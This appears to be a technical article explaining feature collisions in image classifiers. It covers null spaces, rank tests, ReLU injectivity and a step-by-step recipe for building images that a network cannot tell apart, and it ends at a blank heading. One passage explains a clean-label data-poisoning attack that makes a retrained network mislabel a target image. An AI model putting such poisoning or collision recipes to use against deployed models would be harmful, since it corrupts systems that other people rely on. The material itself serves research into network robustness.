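# Feature collisions in neural networks: building inputs that are classified like unrelated examples

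## What it means for two inputs to collide

A feature collision is a pair of different inputs that produce the same activations at some layer of a neural network, and therefore the same output. For example, photographs of two unrelated things can produce identical activations partway through an image classifier, so everything the classifier computes after that point is also identical. Researchers construct such pairs, mostly for image classifiers, to find out which differences between inputs a network discards. Some methods adjust one input step by step until its activations nearly match those of the other. Others make the activations exactly equal, using either linear algebra or a network that can run backwards.

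### A classifier as a chain of layers

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers (for an image, its pixel values), and passes it through a chain of layers. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, the biases, both of which are set by training. The result, Wx + b, contains one number for each unit in the layer, called the unit's pre-activation. An activation function then acts on each pre-activation separately. The most important one here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(v) = max(v, 0). The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, also called features, and the next layer takes them as input.

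The last layer has no ReLU. It produces one score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A network with three layers therefore computes

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), z = W₃h₂ + b₃,

where h₁ and h₂ are hidden activations and z is the list of logits.

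### Three levels of match

Two inputs can match at different points along this chain. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe the possibilities through pre-images, where the pre-image belonging to an input x is the set of all inputs that give the same result as x. They distinguish three:

1. the layer pre-image, whose members share x's activations at a chosen hidden layer;
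2. the logit pre-image, whose members share all of x's logits;
3. the argmax pre-image, whose members share only x's predicted class.

Each kind of match implies the ones below it in the list. After training, a layer's output depends only on its input, so equal h₁ gives equal h₂, equal h₂ gives equal z, and equal z gives a largest entry in the same position.

Two inputs that match at a later stage of the network can still differ at an earlier one. The logits (4, 5) and (0, 9) both select the second class, but softmax gives that class a probability of about 73% in the first case and 99.99% in the second. Equal probabilities do not guarantee equal logits either. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (4, 5) and (14, 15) give the same probabilities. Two different lists of hidden activations can also produce the same logits, since a matrix can map different lists to the same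 result.

### A collision worked by hand

The matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) turns three numbers into two: the first plus the third, and the second plus the third.

- (1, 2, 3) becomes (1 + 3, 2 + 3) = (4, 5).
- (2, 3, 2) becomes (2 + 2, 3 + 2) = (4, 5).

The two inputs differ by (1, 1, −1), which the matrix maps to (0, 0). The vectors that a matrix maps to zero make up its null space. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to an input leaves the output unchanged, so (11, 12, −7) also maps to (4, 5), and a whole line of inputs collides with the reference example. If this matrix is the first layer of a network with zero biases, ReLU leaves (4, 5) unchanged, and all later layers receive the same two numbers for every input on that line. Whether a real first layer has such directions depends on its rank and dimensions.

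Inputs can also collide because ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If a unit computes v = x − 10, the inputs 5 and 0 give pre-activations of −5 and −10, and ReLU turns both into 0. Pre-activations of 5 and 10 would have stayed different, so inputs can collide this way only where a unit's pre-activation is zero or below. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019) used this property to search for colliding inputs in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*. In *Exact feature collisions in neural networks*, Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues (2026) focus on the weights instead, because every network has weights, while newer architectures have increasingly replaced ReLU with other activation functions. A collision in the null space happens before any activation function is applied, so it doesn't depend on which one the network uses.

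A match at one layer may not carry forward to later layers if a connection bypasses that layer. Many modern networks have these bypasses, called residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer is a bare ReLU, the block computes v + ReLU(v). The values −5 and −10 collide at the ReLU, which maps both to 0, but the block outputs −5 and −10. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, encountered this problem when they generated images and sounds to match a natural one at a chosen stage of a network. They chose only stages where all branches had rejoined, which ensured that the later stages matched as well. Stages before the chosen one generally did not match.

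### Exact and approximate collisions

A collision is exact when the activations are equal in real arithmetic, as in the example with (4, 5). Computers store numbers to finite precision, so the computed activations usually differ slightly even in an exact collision. Ozbulak and colleagues measured this error in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by feeding in images made only of directions that the first layer should map to zero. The largest values they found, at the first layer and the later stages, were within about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of zero.

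In an approximate collision, the activations or outputs differ by a small amount, but the literature has no common standard for how small. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, stopped their search when two lists of 2,048 features were less than 3 units apart, because 3 was the smallest distance between any two of their training images. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, used a threshold of 10⁻⁶ when they looked for different prompts with the same final internal state, and found none. The two thresholds cannot be compared directly, since activations in different networks have different scales. A distance is easier to interpret when it is compared with the distances between ordinary inputs, as in Shafahi and colleagues' threshold. Feather and colleagues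 similarly required the match to be far better than the match between randomly chosen pairs of training examples, on three measures.

Activation functions without ReLU's flat stretch can still produce approximate collisions. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, never gives two different inputs exactly the same value, but its results for 10 and 20 differ by less than 0.00005. Li and colleagues note that their observations hold approximately for any function that levels off like this.

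An approximate collision at one layer does not guarantee a match at later layers. The logits (4.00, 4.01) and (4.01, 4.00) differ by only 0.01 in each place but select different classes. The risk is greater at a hidden layer, because a later weight of 1,000 turns a difference of 0.01 into one of 10. Feather and colleagues therefore also required the network to give the constructed input the same class as the natural one. An exact collision does not need this check in theory, but on a real computer it is an easy way to catch mistakes.

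### Where the term comes from

The word "collision" comes from hashing. A hash function condenses a message into a short digest, and a collision is a pair of different messages with the same digest. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, fits any function: "a pair of distinct input values that yield the same output value". Li and colleagues borrowed the word for inputs that produce the same activations at some layer of a network.

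Cryptographers also distinguish between problems by who chooses the inputs. In collision-finding, the searcher chooses both, while in the second-preimage problem one input is given and the searcher must find another that collides with it. The second problem is at least as hard, since any solution to it is also a collision. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) make this distinction for a single-layer network in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, treating the network's weights as the input and its data as fixed. Most constructions for image classifiers start from a given reference example, so a cryptographer would call their results second preimages.

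For networks with continuous inputs, the distinction makes little difference to the searcher. The hand-worked example began from a fixed input, (1, 2, 3), and adding a null-space direction was enough to produce a collision. In *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) study only inputs made of +1 and −1 because continuous inputs allow trivial collisions through the null space.

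"Feature collision" already had a narrower meaning when Li and colleagues adopted it. Shafahi and colleagues had used it a year earlier for data poisoning, an attack in which someone slips a doctored image into a network's training data. Their attacker wants the network, after retraining, to mislabel one particular test image, say a photograph t of a fish. The attacker picks a photograph s of a dog and looks for the image x that minimises

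‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − s‖²,

where f(x) stands for the activations of the network's penultimate layer. The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the fish. The second keeps the pixels of x near those of the dog, and the number β sets how much that closeness counts. A person checking the training data sees a dog and labels it "dog". Retraining then shifts the boundary between the classes until the doctored image falls on the dog side, and the fish, whose features lie almost at the same point, tends to go with it. With only the last layer retrained on a two-class task of dogs and fish, a single doctored image was enough in all 1,099 of Shafahi and colleagues' trials.

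Here, the fish is the reference example and the dog is the look-alike image. A poison must be close to the reference example in feature space and also close to the look-alike. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) explains that closeness to the look-alike preserves the label a person would give. Li and colleagues keep only the first requirement, so their colliding inputs need not resemble any particular image. A successful poison is therefore an approximate collision in their sense, but such a collision may be useless as a poison.

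### A small change or a large one

The doctored dog also connects collisions with adversarial examples, the better-known failure of neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced that term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they found that a barely perceptible change to a correctly classified image could make a network misclassify it. Li and colleagues present collisions as in some sense the opposite, a large change with no effect on the output, but the same image can fit both descriptions.

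Jacobsen and colleagues show how. They write D(x) for the class the network predicts and o(x) for the class given by an oracle, meaning whatever settles the true label, usually a human judge. An invariance-based adversarial example is then an input x* that lies in one of the pre-images of another input x, so that the network's activations, logits or predicted class are the same for both, although o(x*) ≠ o(x). Now take a single constructed image x* and describe it from two starting points:

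- from x₁, the image it resembles: D(x*) ≠ D(x₁) and o(x*) = o(x₁);
- from x₂, the image whose output it shares: D(x*) = D(x₂) and o(x*) ≠ o(x₂).

Before any retraining, the network classifies the doctored dog as a fish. Compared with the original dog photograph, the doctored image is an ordinary adversarial example, since a tiny change has flipped the classification. The same image can also be described as the fish photograph changed so much that it now shows a dog, while the classification has stayed "fish". According to Jacobsen and colleagues, the two descriptions are equivalent only if the size of the change is not limited.

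Without a limit, though, the definition is very easy to satisfy at the level of the predicted class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, observe that a picture of an 8 can be paired with any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. Ordinary errors produce many such pairs. The network that Jacobsen and colleagues built for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, got 29.5% of the validation images wrong with its first guess, and each of those images forms a pair with a correctly classified photograph of the class it was mistaken for. A shared predicted class is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond a misclassification. Ordinary errors are much less likely to produce equal logits or equal hidden activations. Jacobsen and colleagues' own examples, which they made with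 an invertible network, match in all 1,000 logits.

Tramèr and colleagues look only at the predicted class, but they add two requirements. x* must lie within a stated distance ε of x, and people must recognise x* as a member of another class, which excludes unrecognisable images. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the network still classifies it as a 3. Many collisions fail this stricter test. The images that Feather and colleagues matched at late stages of a network often looked like noise, and people sorting them into 16 categories performed close to chance. Those images produce approximately the same activations as the reference example, but people don't recognise them as members of another class.

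Anyone who claims that a network confuses dissimilar inputs therefore has to specify what the constructed input is dissimilar to, and who judged it so. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) shows pairs of images with nearly identical penultimate-layer activations and drastically different content, comparing the two images in each pair with each other. Li and colleagues generate many inputs that collide with one reference example. To a person, all of these inputs look clearly different from the reference, but some look much like each other.

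Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether an image's content has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same total size as that change to the original. The noisy picture still shows a goldfinch. In experiments on handwritten digits, they asked a group of people instead, and counted a label as changed only if more than 70% agreed on the new one.

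The latest evidence is against using another neural network in place of human judges. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four classifiers trained to withstand small adversarial changes and generated 1,008 images on which pairs of them strongly disagreed. They then had 60 people choose between the two disputed labels. On images built to set it against another model, each classifier predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as chance (50%). The majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Seventeen other robust classifiers, not used to make the images, did better than the original four, agreeing with participants 67.3% of the time on average, but participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

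## Testing whether a network's first layer allows exact collisions

An image classifier takes in far more numbers than it outputs, so some different inputs must produce the same logits, but knowing this doesn't help find them. Collisions at the first layer are easier to find because a short computation on the weights can reveal them, though not every network has them.

### What counting guarantees

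A typical ImageNet classifier takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and outputs 1,000 logits. If the classifier were linear, some inputs would have to collide, since 1,000 linear equations cannot uniquely determine 150,528 unknowns. Real classifiers are nonlinear but continuous, meaning that their outputs never jump. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that Brouwer's invariance of domain, a theorem about continuous maps, leads to the same conclusion for them.

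According to the theorem, a continuous injective map from n-dimensional space to itself sends open sets to open sets, where a set is open if every point in it can move slightly in any direction without leaving the set. If a classifier never gave two images the same logits, appending 149,528 zeros to its logits would make it a continuous injective map from 150,528-dimensional space to itself. Its set of outputs would then have to be open, but changing any of the appended zeros gives a point outside that set. So the classifier cannot be injective.

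This argument derives a contradiction without ever identifying two images. It applies just as well to a tiny neighbourhood of one photograph, so the colliding images may look identical to a person. Nor does it promise a partner for a chosen reference example. A small ReLU network can compute

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) = |x| + |y|,

which turns two numbers into one. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) collide, but (0, 0) is the only input that gives 0.

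Such isolated inputs are rare. A ReLU network is linear around almost every input, so the logits stay constant along at least 149,528 independent directions until some unit switches on or off. Li and colleagues use a related property to search for whole regions of colliding inputs. All of this assumes real-valued pixels, so stored images need a different count.

Counting can also show how far into a network a collision is first guaranteed. The four main stages of ResNet-50 end with 802,816, 401,408, 200,704 and 100,352 activations. Only the last number is smaller than the number of pixel values, so counting guarantees a collision by the end of the last stage but doesn't determine whether one occurs in the earlier stages.

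### The rank-nullity test

Before its activation function, the first layer is linear apart from the biases, which cancel when two inputs are compared. Linear algebra therefore gives a definite answer. The weight matrix W has one row per unit and one column per input. The rank of W is the number of independent rows, and the rank-nullity theorem states that

rank + nullity = number of inputs.

The nullity of the first layer's weight matrix is the dimension of its null space. If the nullity is at least 1, the null space contains a non-zero vector φ, and every reference example x collides with x + φ. The test needs no data or search. The rank cannot exceed the number of units, so the nullity is at least the number of inputs minus the number of units. A layer with fewer units than inputs therefore always allows exact collisions.

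Ozbulak and colleagues state the test in terms of eigenvalues. W has a null direction exactly when zero is an eigenvalue of the square matrix WᵀW. They prove that this condition is necessary for a weight-based collision at any layer, but sufficient only at the first. At a later layer, φ has to be added to a list of activations v, and some image has to produce v + φ. Often no image can, for example when the preceding layer ends in a ReLU and φ would make a zero activation negative.

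The 2022 preprint by Ozbulak and colleagues made the stronger claim that a single non-injective layer anywhere makes the whole network non-injective. The published version no longer relies on this claim. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample in which an injective ReLU layer is followed by a second ReLU layer whose matrix is the identity. The second layer maps all negative numbers to zero, but it never receives any, so the whole network is still injective. Similarly, a layer may never receive two inputs that differ only along one of its null directions, so the 40,701 null directions that Ozbulak and colleagues find across 36 of ResNet-50's weight matrices are not a count of collisions between images.

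### Counts for trained networks

The first layer of an image network usually applies the same units to each small patch of the image. Ozbulak and colleagues run the test on the matrix for a single patch, so the number of inputs is the number of pixel values in a patch. The table compares their results with the nullity that the layer's dimensions guarantee. DeiT and ViT are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence. Lite R-ASPP labels each pixel of an image, and the others are convolutional classifiers.

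| Model | Values per patch | Units | Guaranteed nullity | Nullity reported by Ozbulak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 | 192 | 576 | 576 |
| AlexNet | 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 | 64 | 299 | 299 |
| ResNet-50 | 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 | 64 | 83 | 84 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 | 64 | 83 | 85 |
| Lite R-ASPP | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 16 | 11 | 11 |
| ViT-Base | 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 | 768 | 0 | 13 |
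| DeiT-Base | 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 | 768 | 0 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Inception-V3 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-Large | 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

The AlexNet row uses the version in the PyTorch software library, which has 64 units in its first layer instead of the original 96. Subtracting the number of units from the number of inputs gives nearly all of the reported numbers. Ozbulak and colleagues list a nullity of 84 for a segmentation model called MobileNet-V3, but the model is probably mislabelled. A nullity of 84 fits a ResNet, and a MobileNet-V3 first layer has only 27 inputs, so its nullity cannot exceed 27.

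The small excesses over the guaranteed nullity depend on how the rank is computed. Software finds the rank from the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. A null direction has a singular value of zero, but because of rounding, computed values are rarely exactly zero, so the software treats everything below a cut-off as zero. A common default cut-off is the largest singular value times the matrix's larger dimension times the relative rounding error. For a 768 × 768 matrix, that is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ of the largest singular value in single precision and about 2 × 10⁻¹³ in double precision. A direction with a singular value one millionth of the largest therefore counts as null in single precision but not in double.

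For ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, Ozbulak and colleagues report a nullity of 13, while *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports 2. Different cut-offs or different checkpoints (saved sets of weights from separate training runs) could explain the gap. The checkpoint does affect the nullity in ResNet-18, whose first layer has the same dimensions as ResNet-50's and therefore a guaranteed nullity of at least 83. In their supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues report 90 for the standard checkpoint, and 84, 83 and 83 for three checkpoints trained to resist adversarial examples.

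The guaranteed directions give exact collisions whatever the weights. An extra direction does so only if the rows of the weight matrix are exactly linearly dependent, as when one unit's weights are all zero. Otherwise the collision is approximate, and the error grows with the size of the change to the input. For example, along a direction with a singular value of 10⁻⁵, a change of length 1,000 shifts the pre-activations by 0.01.

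### When patches overlap

A null vector of the patch matrix is a change to one patch. A collision between whole images requires combining such changes across the image. In most convolutional networks the patches overlap, so the changes must agree on the pixels they share.

A convolutional layer moves a window across the image in steps of a fixed length, the stride, and applies the same units, called filters, at every position. The patch matrix maps one window to the outputs at that position, and a much larger matrix maps the whole image to all the outputs. Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, call these matrices the window map and the signal map. An image is null for the layer only if every window holds a null vector of the patch matrix. Neighbouring windows share pixels, so their null vectors must agree on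 those pixels.

Sometimes they can't. Consider a one-dimensional layer with a window of three numbers, a stride of 1 and two filters, (1, 0, −1) and (2, −1, 0). The patch matrix has nullity 3 − 2 = 1, and its null vectors are the multiples of (1, 2, 1). For a signal s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, … to be null, its first two windows must satisfy

(s₁, s₂, s₃) = a(1, 2, 1) and (s₂, s₃, s₄) = b(1, 2, 1).

The shared number s₂ requires 2a = b, and s₃ requires a = 2b. Together they give a = 4a, so a and b are both zero. The same reasoning applies to every later pair of windows, so the whole signal is zero. The patch matrix has a null direction, but no two signals collide before the activation function.

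Laying copies of the null vector end to end does not help, because some windows span two copies. In the signal 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, the second window is (2, 1, 1), and the filter (1, 0, −1) maps it to 1 instead of 0. Some null vectors can fill overlapping windows. If every window had to be a multiple of (1, 2, 4), the signal 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 would work. Even this signal fails if the layer pads its edges with zeros, because padding creates the window (0, 1, 2), which is not a multiple of (1, 2, 4).

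The dimensions of ResNet-50's first layer suggest that no null image exists, though this argument is not in Ozbulak and colleagues' paper. The layer's 7 × 7 window moves 2 pixels at a time, so each output position adds 12 new input values (a 2 × 2 block of pixels in three colours) and 64 equations, one per filter. Over the whole image, that makes 802,816 equations in 150,528 unknowns. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet, 2021) gives the general size of the whole-image matrix as MN² rows by CS²N² columns, for M filters, C colour channels, stride S and N × N output positions.

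More equations than unknowns do not rule out a null image, since some equations might repeat others. For almost all weights, though, enough of them are independent:

1. Give 12 of the 64 filters a single weight of 1 each, placed so that together they copy the 12 new values to the output. Every pixel of the image then appears somewhere in the output, so the layer has no null image.
2. A null image exists only if the determinant of every 150,528 × 150,528 block of the whole-image matrix is zero. These determinants are polynomials in the filter weights, and step 1 shows that at least one of them is not zero everywhere.
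3. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore leave no null image, with probability 1.

Because training does not draw weights at random, this comparison gives reason for doubt but does not prove anything about a particular checkpoint. It also casts doubt on AlexNet's 299 directions, where each position has 48 new values but 64 equations, and on Lite R-ASPP's 11, where each position has 12 new values but 16 equations.

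Ozbulak and colleagues present colliding photographs for ResNet-50. Their argument for convolutional layers represents an image as a list of patches and adds a null vector to each patch. This proves a collision between two lists of patches, but a changed list corresponds to an image only if every copy of a pixel has changed by the same amount. Their supplement says that the null vectors take the form of an image "by repetition" and can be added to photographs as they are, but it describes no step that makes overlapping patches agree. The preprint measures the input of a convolutional first layer after unfolding, which copies each window into a separate row. The near-zero outputs it reports for ResNet-50 are what one would expect from changing the unfolded list, so they do not settle whether two images collide. Settling that would require building the finished image, running it through the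 ordinary network and comparing the first-layer outputs with those of the original.

One can also test a given checkpoint without building any image, by computing the singular values of the whole-image matrix. For ResNet-50 this matrix has about 1.2 × 10¹¹ entries, so computing its singular values directly is impractical. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) avoid this in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* by using the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution with stride 1 acts on each frequency separately, so the large matrix splits into one small matrix per frequency.

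Senderovich and colleagues extend the formula to larger strides. A layer with stride s is equivalent to one with stride 1 and s² times as many input channels, as *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) also shows. ResNet-50's first layer then becomes 12,544 matrices of 64 rows and 12 columns, and a null image exists if any of them has rank below 12. Because ResNet-50 pads with zeros instead of wrapping around, the answer is only approximate near the edges. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) describes another scalable method that can also return the singular vectors, and any vector whose singular value is zero would be a null image.

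The patch test is still reliable when the nullity is 0. If the only null patch is all zeros, every window of a null image must be all zeros, and so must the image. VGG-16 and Inception-V3 therefore have no nonzero null images if their patch matrices have nullity 0.

In vision transformers, a positive result is reliable too. The patches do not overlap, so any choice of null vectors, one per patch, forms an image. DeiT-Tiny divides an image into 196 patches with 576 null directions each, so an image can change in 112,896 dimensions, three quarters of the total, without changing the first layer's output. Liu and colleagues give the general rule that null directions must exist whenever cr² > d, for patches of r × r pixels with c colours and d units. No connection bypasses this layer, so the rest of the transformer receives the same numbers for the original and changed images.

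### Do wider layers collide more?

Adding units to the first layer can lower its nullity or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, because each unit adds an equation that a null vector has to satisfy. For example, a single unit with weights (1, 0) ignores the second of its two inputs, but adding a unit with weights (0, 1) leaves no null direction. This is the opposite of the effect that Ozbulak and colleagues describe. They argue that wider networks are more likely to have collisions, and they suggest compact networks as a way to reduce them.

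Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in trained vision transformers with 16-pixel patches. The nullity falls as the number of units increases, from 576 with 192 units to 384 with 384 units, 2 with 768 and 0 with 1,024. Larger patches raise the nullity because they add inputs. With 32-pixel patches, even the 1,024-unit model has a nullity of 2,048.

Widening a layer can add null directions in the next layer, which receives the extra units as inputs. If that next layer keeps the same number of units, each new input can raise its nullity by one. This helps explain why Ozbulak and colleagues' total nullities over all layers rise with model size, from 7,490 for DeiT-Tiny to 27,653 for DeiT-Base and 73,780 for ViT-Large, while the first-layer nullities fall from 576 to 1 and 0. Null directions in later layers cause collisions between images only if the earlier layers can produce the changed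 activations.

The mathematical argument for the width claim also has a gap. The preprint states that adding an input or a unit can never increase the smallest eigenvalue that the test examines. This is true for inputs but not for units. In the example with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding the second unit raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0 to 1.

The supplement to the published paper replaces this statement with one about random matrices, in which the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as the number of inputs grows. The result it cites is for square matrices, where the layer has as many units as inputs. Ozbulak and colleagues say that the argument extends to other shapes, but it fails for a layer that always has twice as many units as inputs. By standard results on random matrices, the smallest eigenvalue of such a layer is near 0.17n for n inputs, so it grows with n. Even in the square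 case, the smallest eigenvalue is almost surely nonzero, so the collisions are only approximate.

### When a ReLU layer is injective

Even if a first layer has no null directions, the ReLU that follows it can still produce exact collisions. For example, a unit that computes x − 10 gives negative values for the inputs 5 and 0, so the ReLU maps both to 0.

Puthawala and colleagues showed that a layer ReLU(Wx) is injective if and only if, for every input x, the rows of W with zero or positive pre-activations span the input space. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose these rows don't span the space at some x. Then some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and a step from x in that direction leaves their pre-activations unchanged. If the step is small enough, the other pre-activations stay negative and ReLU still turns them into zeros, so the two inputs collide exactly.

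An injective ReLU layer with n inputs needs at least 2n units. For almost every x, the units active at x are inactive at −x, so the layer needs at least n units active at x and at least n others active at −x. Exactly 2n units are enough if the weights come in opposite pairs, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

Adding biases can make an injective layer non-injective, but not the reverse. With weights 1 and −1 and no biases, a layer with one input is injective. If both biases are −1, every input between −1 and 1 gives (0, 0). If a layer without biases is not injective, adding them does not remove its collisions at inputs large enough to make the biases negligible. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) states the condition for injectivity with a separate threshold for each unit. It also reconciles this condition with an older criterion by Bruna and colleagues, which needed only a small correction for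 pre-activations exactly at the threshold.

Layers with random weights need considerably more than 2n units to be injective. An input fixed in advance activates about half the units, so a little over 2n are enough to recover it. But injectivity depends on the worst input, which can be chosen after seeing the weights. Puthawala and colleagues give an example with 2.1n units and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution, where the input pointing away from the average of the normalised rows typically activates fewer than n units. They prove that for large n, layers with weights drawn this way are almost never injective with 3.3n units or fewer, and almost always injective with 10.5n or more.

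Later work has closed most of this gap. An early conjecture put the threshold at about 8.34n. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2023) treated the problem as a model from statistical physics and predicted about 6.70n. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) proved that a sharp threshold exists and that the formula behind this prediction is correct. The proof places the threshold between 4n and 7n, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698n.

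These thresholds do not apply directly to trained weights or to convolutional layers, whose weights repeat across the image. Puthawala and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a convolutional layer to be injective on images of any size. When each filter is placed in every possible position inside a box somewhat larger than the filter, the resulting rows must meet the spanning condition there.

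Checking the spanning condition for every input is hard in general. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that deciding whether one ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, even if each unit has at most two non-zero weights. No algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. It is easy to verify that a layer is not injective when given a single input whose active rows fail to span the space, but a proof of injectivity has to cover every possible pattern of active units.

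The best known method for layers with few inputs searches for a failing input by adding active units one at a time. Froese and colleagues show that it needs to try at most d + 1 units at each step, where d is the number of inputs, so it runs in time proportional to (d + 1)^d times a polynomial. For a layer the size of VGG-16's patch matrix, with 27 inputs and 64 units, (d + 1)^d is about 10³⁹. Checking all 2⁶⁴ patterns of active units, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, would be faster but still impractical.

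*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the complexity of deciding injectivity increases with the number of hidden layers. Testing the layers one by one can prove that a network is injective, but a network may have no collisions even if one of its layers fails the test, as the example with the repeated ReLU shows.

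## Building an exact collision from directions the first layer ignores

The rank test shows whether a first layer has null directions, and the same computation can supply them. Ozbulak and colleagues use these directions to build colliding images with a method they call the Null-space search, which adds a multiple of a null vector to the reference example, without trial and error. With a little more algebra, one can also find the colliding image closest to a chosen look-alike image.

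DeiT-Tiny makes a good worked example, because its patches do not overlap and can each be changed separately.

### The Null-space search step by step

For DeiT-Tiny, the procedure is:

1. Arrange the first layer's weights as a matrix W with one row per unit and one column per value in a patch. W has 192 rows and 768 columns.
2. Compute the full singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, and keep the 576 columns of V that have no non-zero singular value. They form a basis of the null space, in which every vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others.
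3. For each patch, choose a null vector φ, multiply it by a scale β and reshape the result into 16 × 16 pixels in three colours.
4. Add these patches to the corresponding patches of the reference example.
5. Run both images through the unmodified network and compare the first-layer outputs and the logits.

Since Wφ = 0, both should match whatever the value of β.

The orientation of the matrix is easy to get wrong. Ozbulak and colleagues write a layer as xᵀW, with one column per unit, but they define the search by Wφ = 0, which fits a matrix with one row per unit. A usable null vector for DeiT-Tiny has 768 entries, one for each value in the patch. If W has one column per unit instead, the search finds no null vectors, because the 192 columns are independent.

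Most image classifiers subtract a mean from each colour and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. The null vectors of W therefore describe changes to the rescaled values, and each colour's entries must be multiplied by its standard deviation to give changes to the original pixels. The mean needs no correction because it cancels when one image is subtracted from another.

One can also do without the basis. For any vector v with one entry per patch value, the formula

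v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

removes everything the layer responds to and leaves only the null part of v. The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when the rows of W are independent. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* applies this formula at the other end of the network, to the last layer of a chest X-ray classifier. That layer turns 1,024 features into five logits, so 1,019 dimensions of the feature space have no effect on the result.

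### Choosing the vectors, the scale and the patches

In DeiT-Tiny, these choices cover 112,896 of an image's 150,528 dimensions. The reference example fixes the other 37,632.

The simplest choice is to use one basis vector everywhere, which repeats the same small tile across the image. Ozbulak and colleagues display 36 basis vectors of ResNet-50 this way, and each gives a pattern in a single colour. Random mixtures of basis vectors look like ordinary noise, and arranging the repetitions deliberately gives other designs. The look of an individual basis vector has no special meaning, because any 576 independent null vectors form an equally good basis for DeiT-Tiny and the software chooses one arbitrarily. Liu and colleagues instead use weighted sums of all the basis vectors, which can produce every pattern in the null space. They show an image whose predictions stay identical after they add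 such a pattern.

The same pattern works on every image, since Wφ = 0 does not involve x. A pattern can also work on two networks if it lies in the null spaces of both first layers. Two null spaces can overlap even if their bases share no vector, so Ozbulak and colleagues were wrong to conclude that collisions cannot transfer between models from finding no common basis vectors among several ResNets. Two ResNet first layers have 64 + 64 = 128 rows between them, acting on 147 inputs, so at least 19 directions per patch are null for both. For two vision transformers with DeiT-Tiny's patch size and 192 units each, the guaranteed overlap is 768 − 384 = 384 directions. The shared directions can be found by stacking the two matrices, expressed in the same pixel scale, and computing the null space of the result.

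How visible the change is depends on the scale β and the range of pixel values. Ozbulak and colleagues report that ResNet-50's prediction stays the same as β rises from 8 to 2,048, the maximum given in a caption, or 8,192, the maximum given in the text. A vector of length 1 with 147 entries has a typical entry of about 0.08, so β = 2,048 changes a typical pixel value by about 169. That is two thirds of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 255, but 169 times the range if they run from 0 to 1.

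Each patch can have its own scale, and a scale of zero leaves the patch unchanged. Ozbulak and colleagues use this to disturb one part of an image and keep the rest intact. Changing only 100 of DeiT-Tiny's patches still leaves 57,600 free dimensions. Noise in the background leaves the pictured object recognisable, so the prediction could reasonably stay the same. Noise that covers the object is therefore a more demanding test.

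### The colliding image closest to a look-alike

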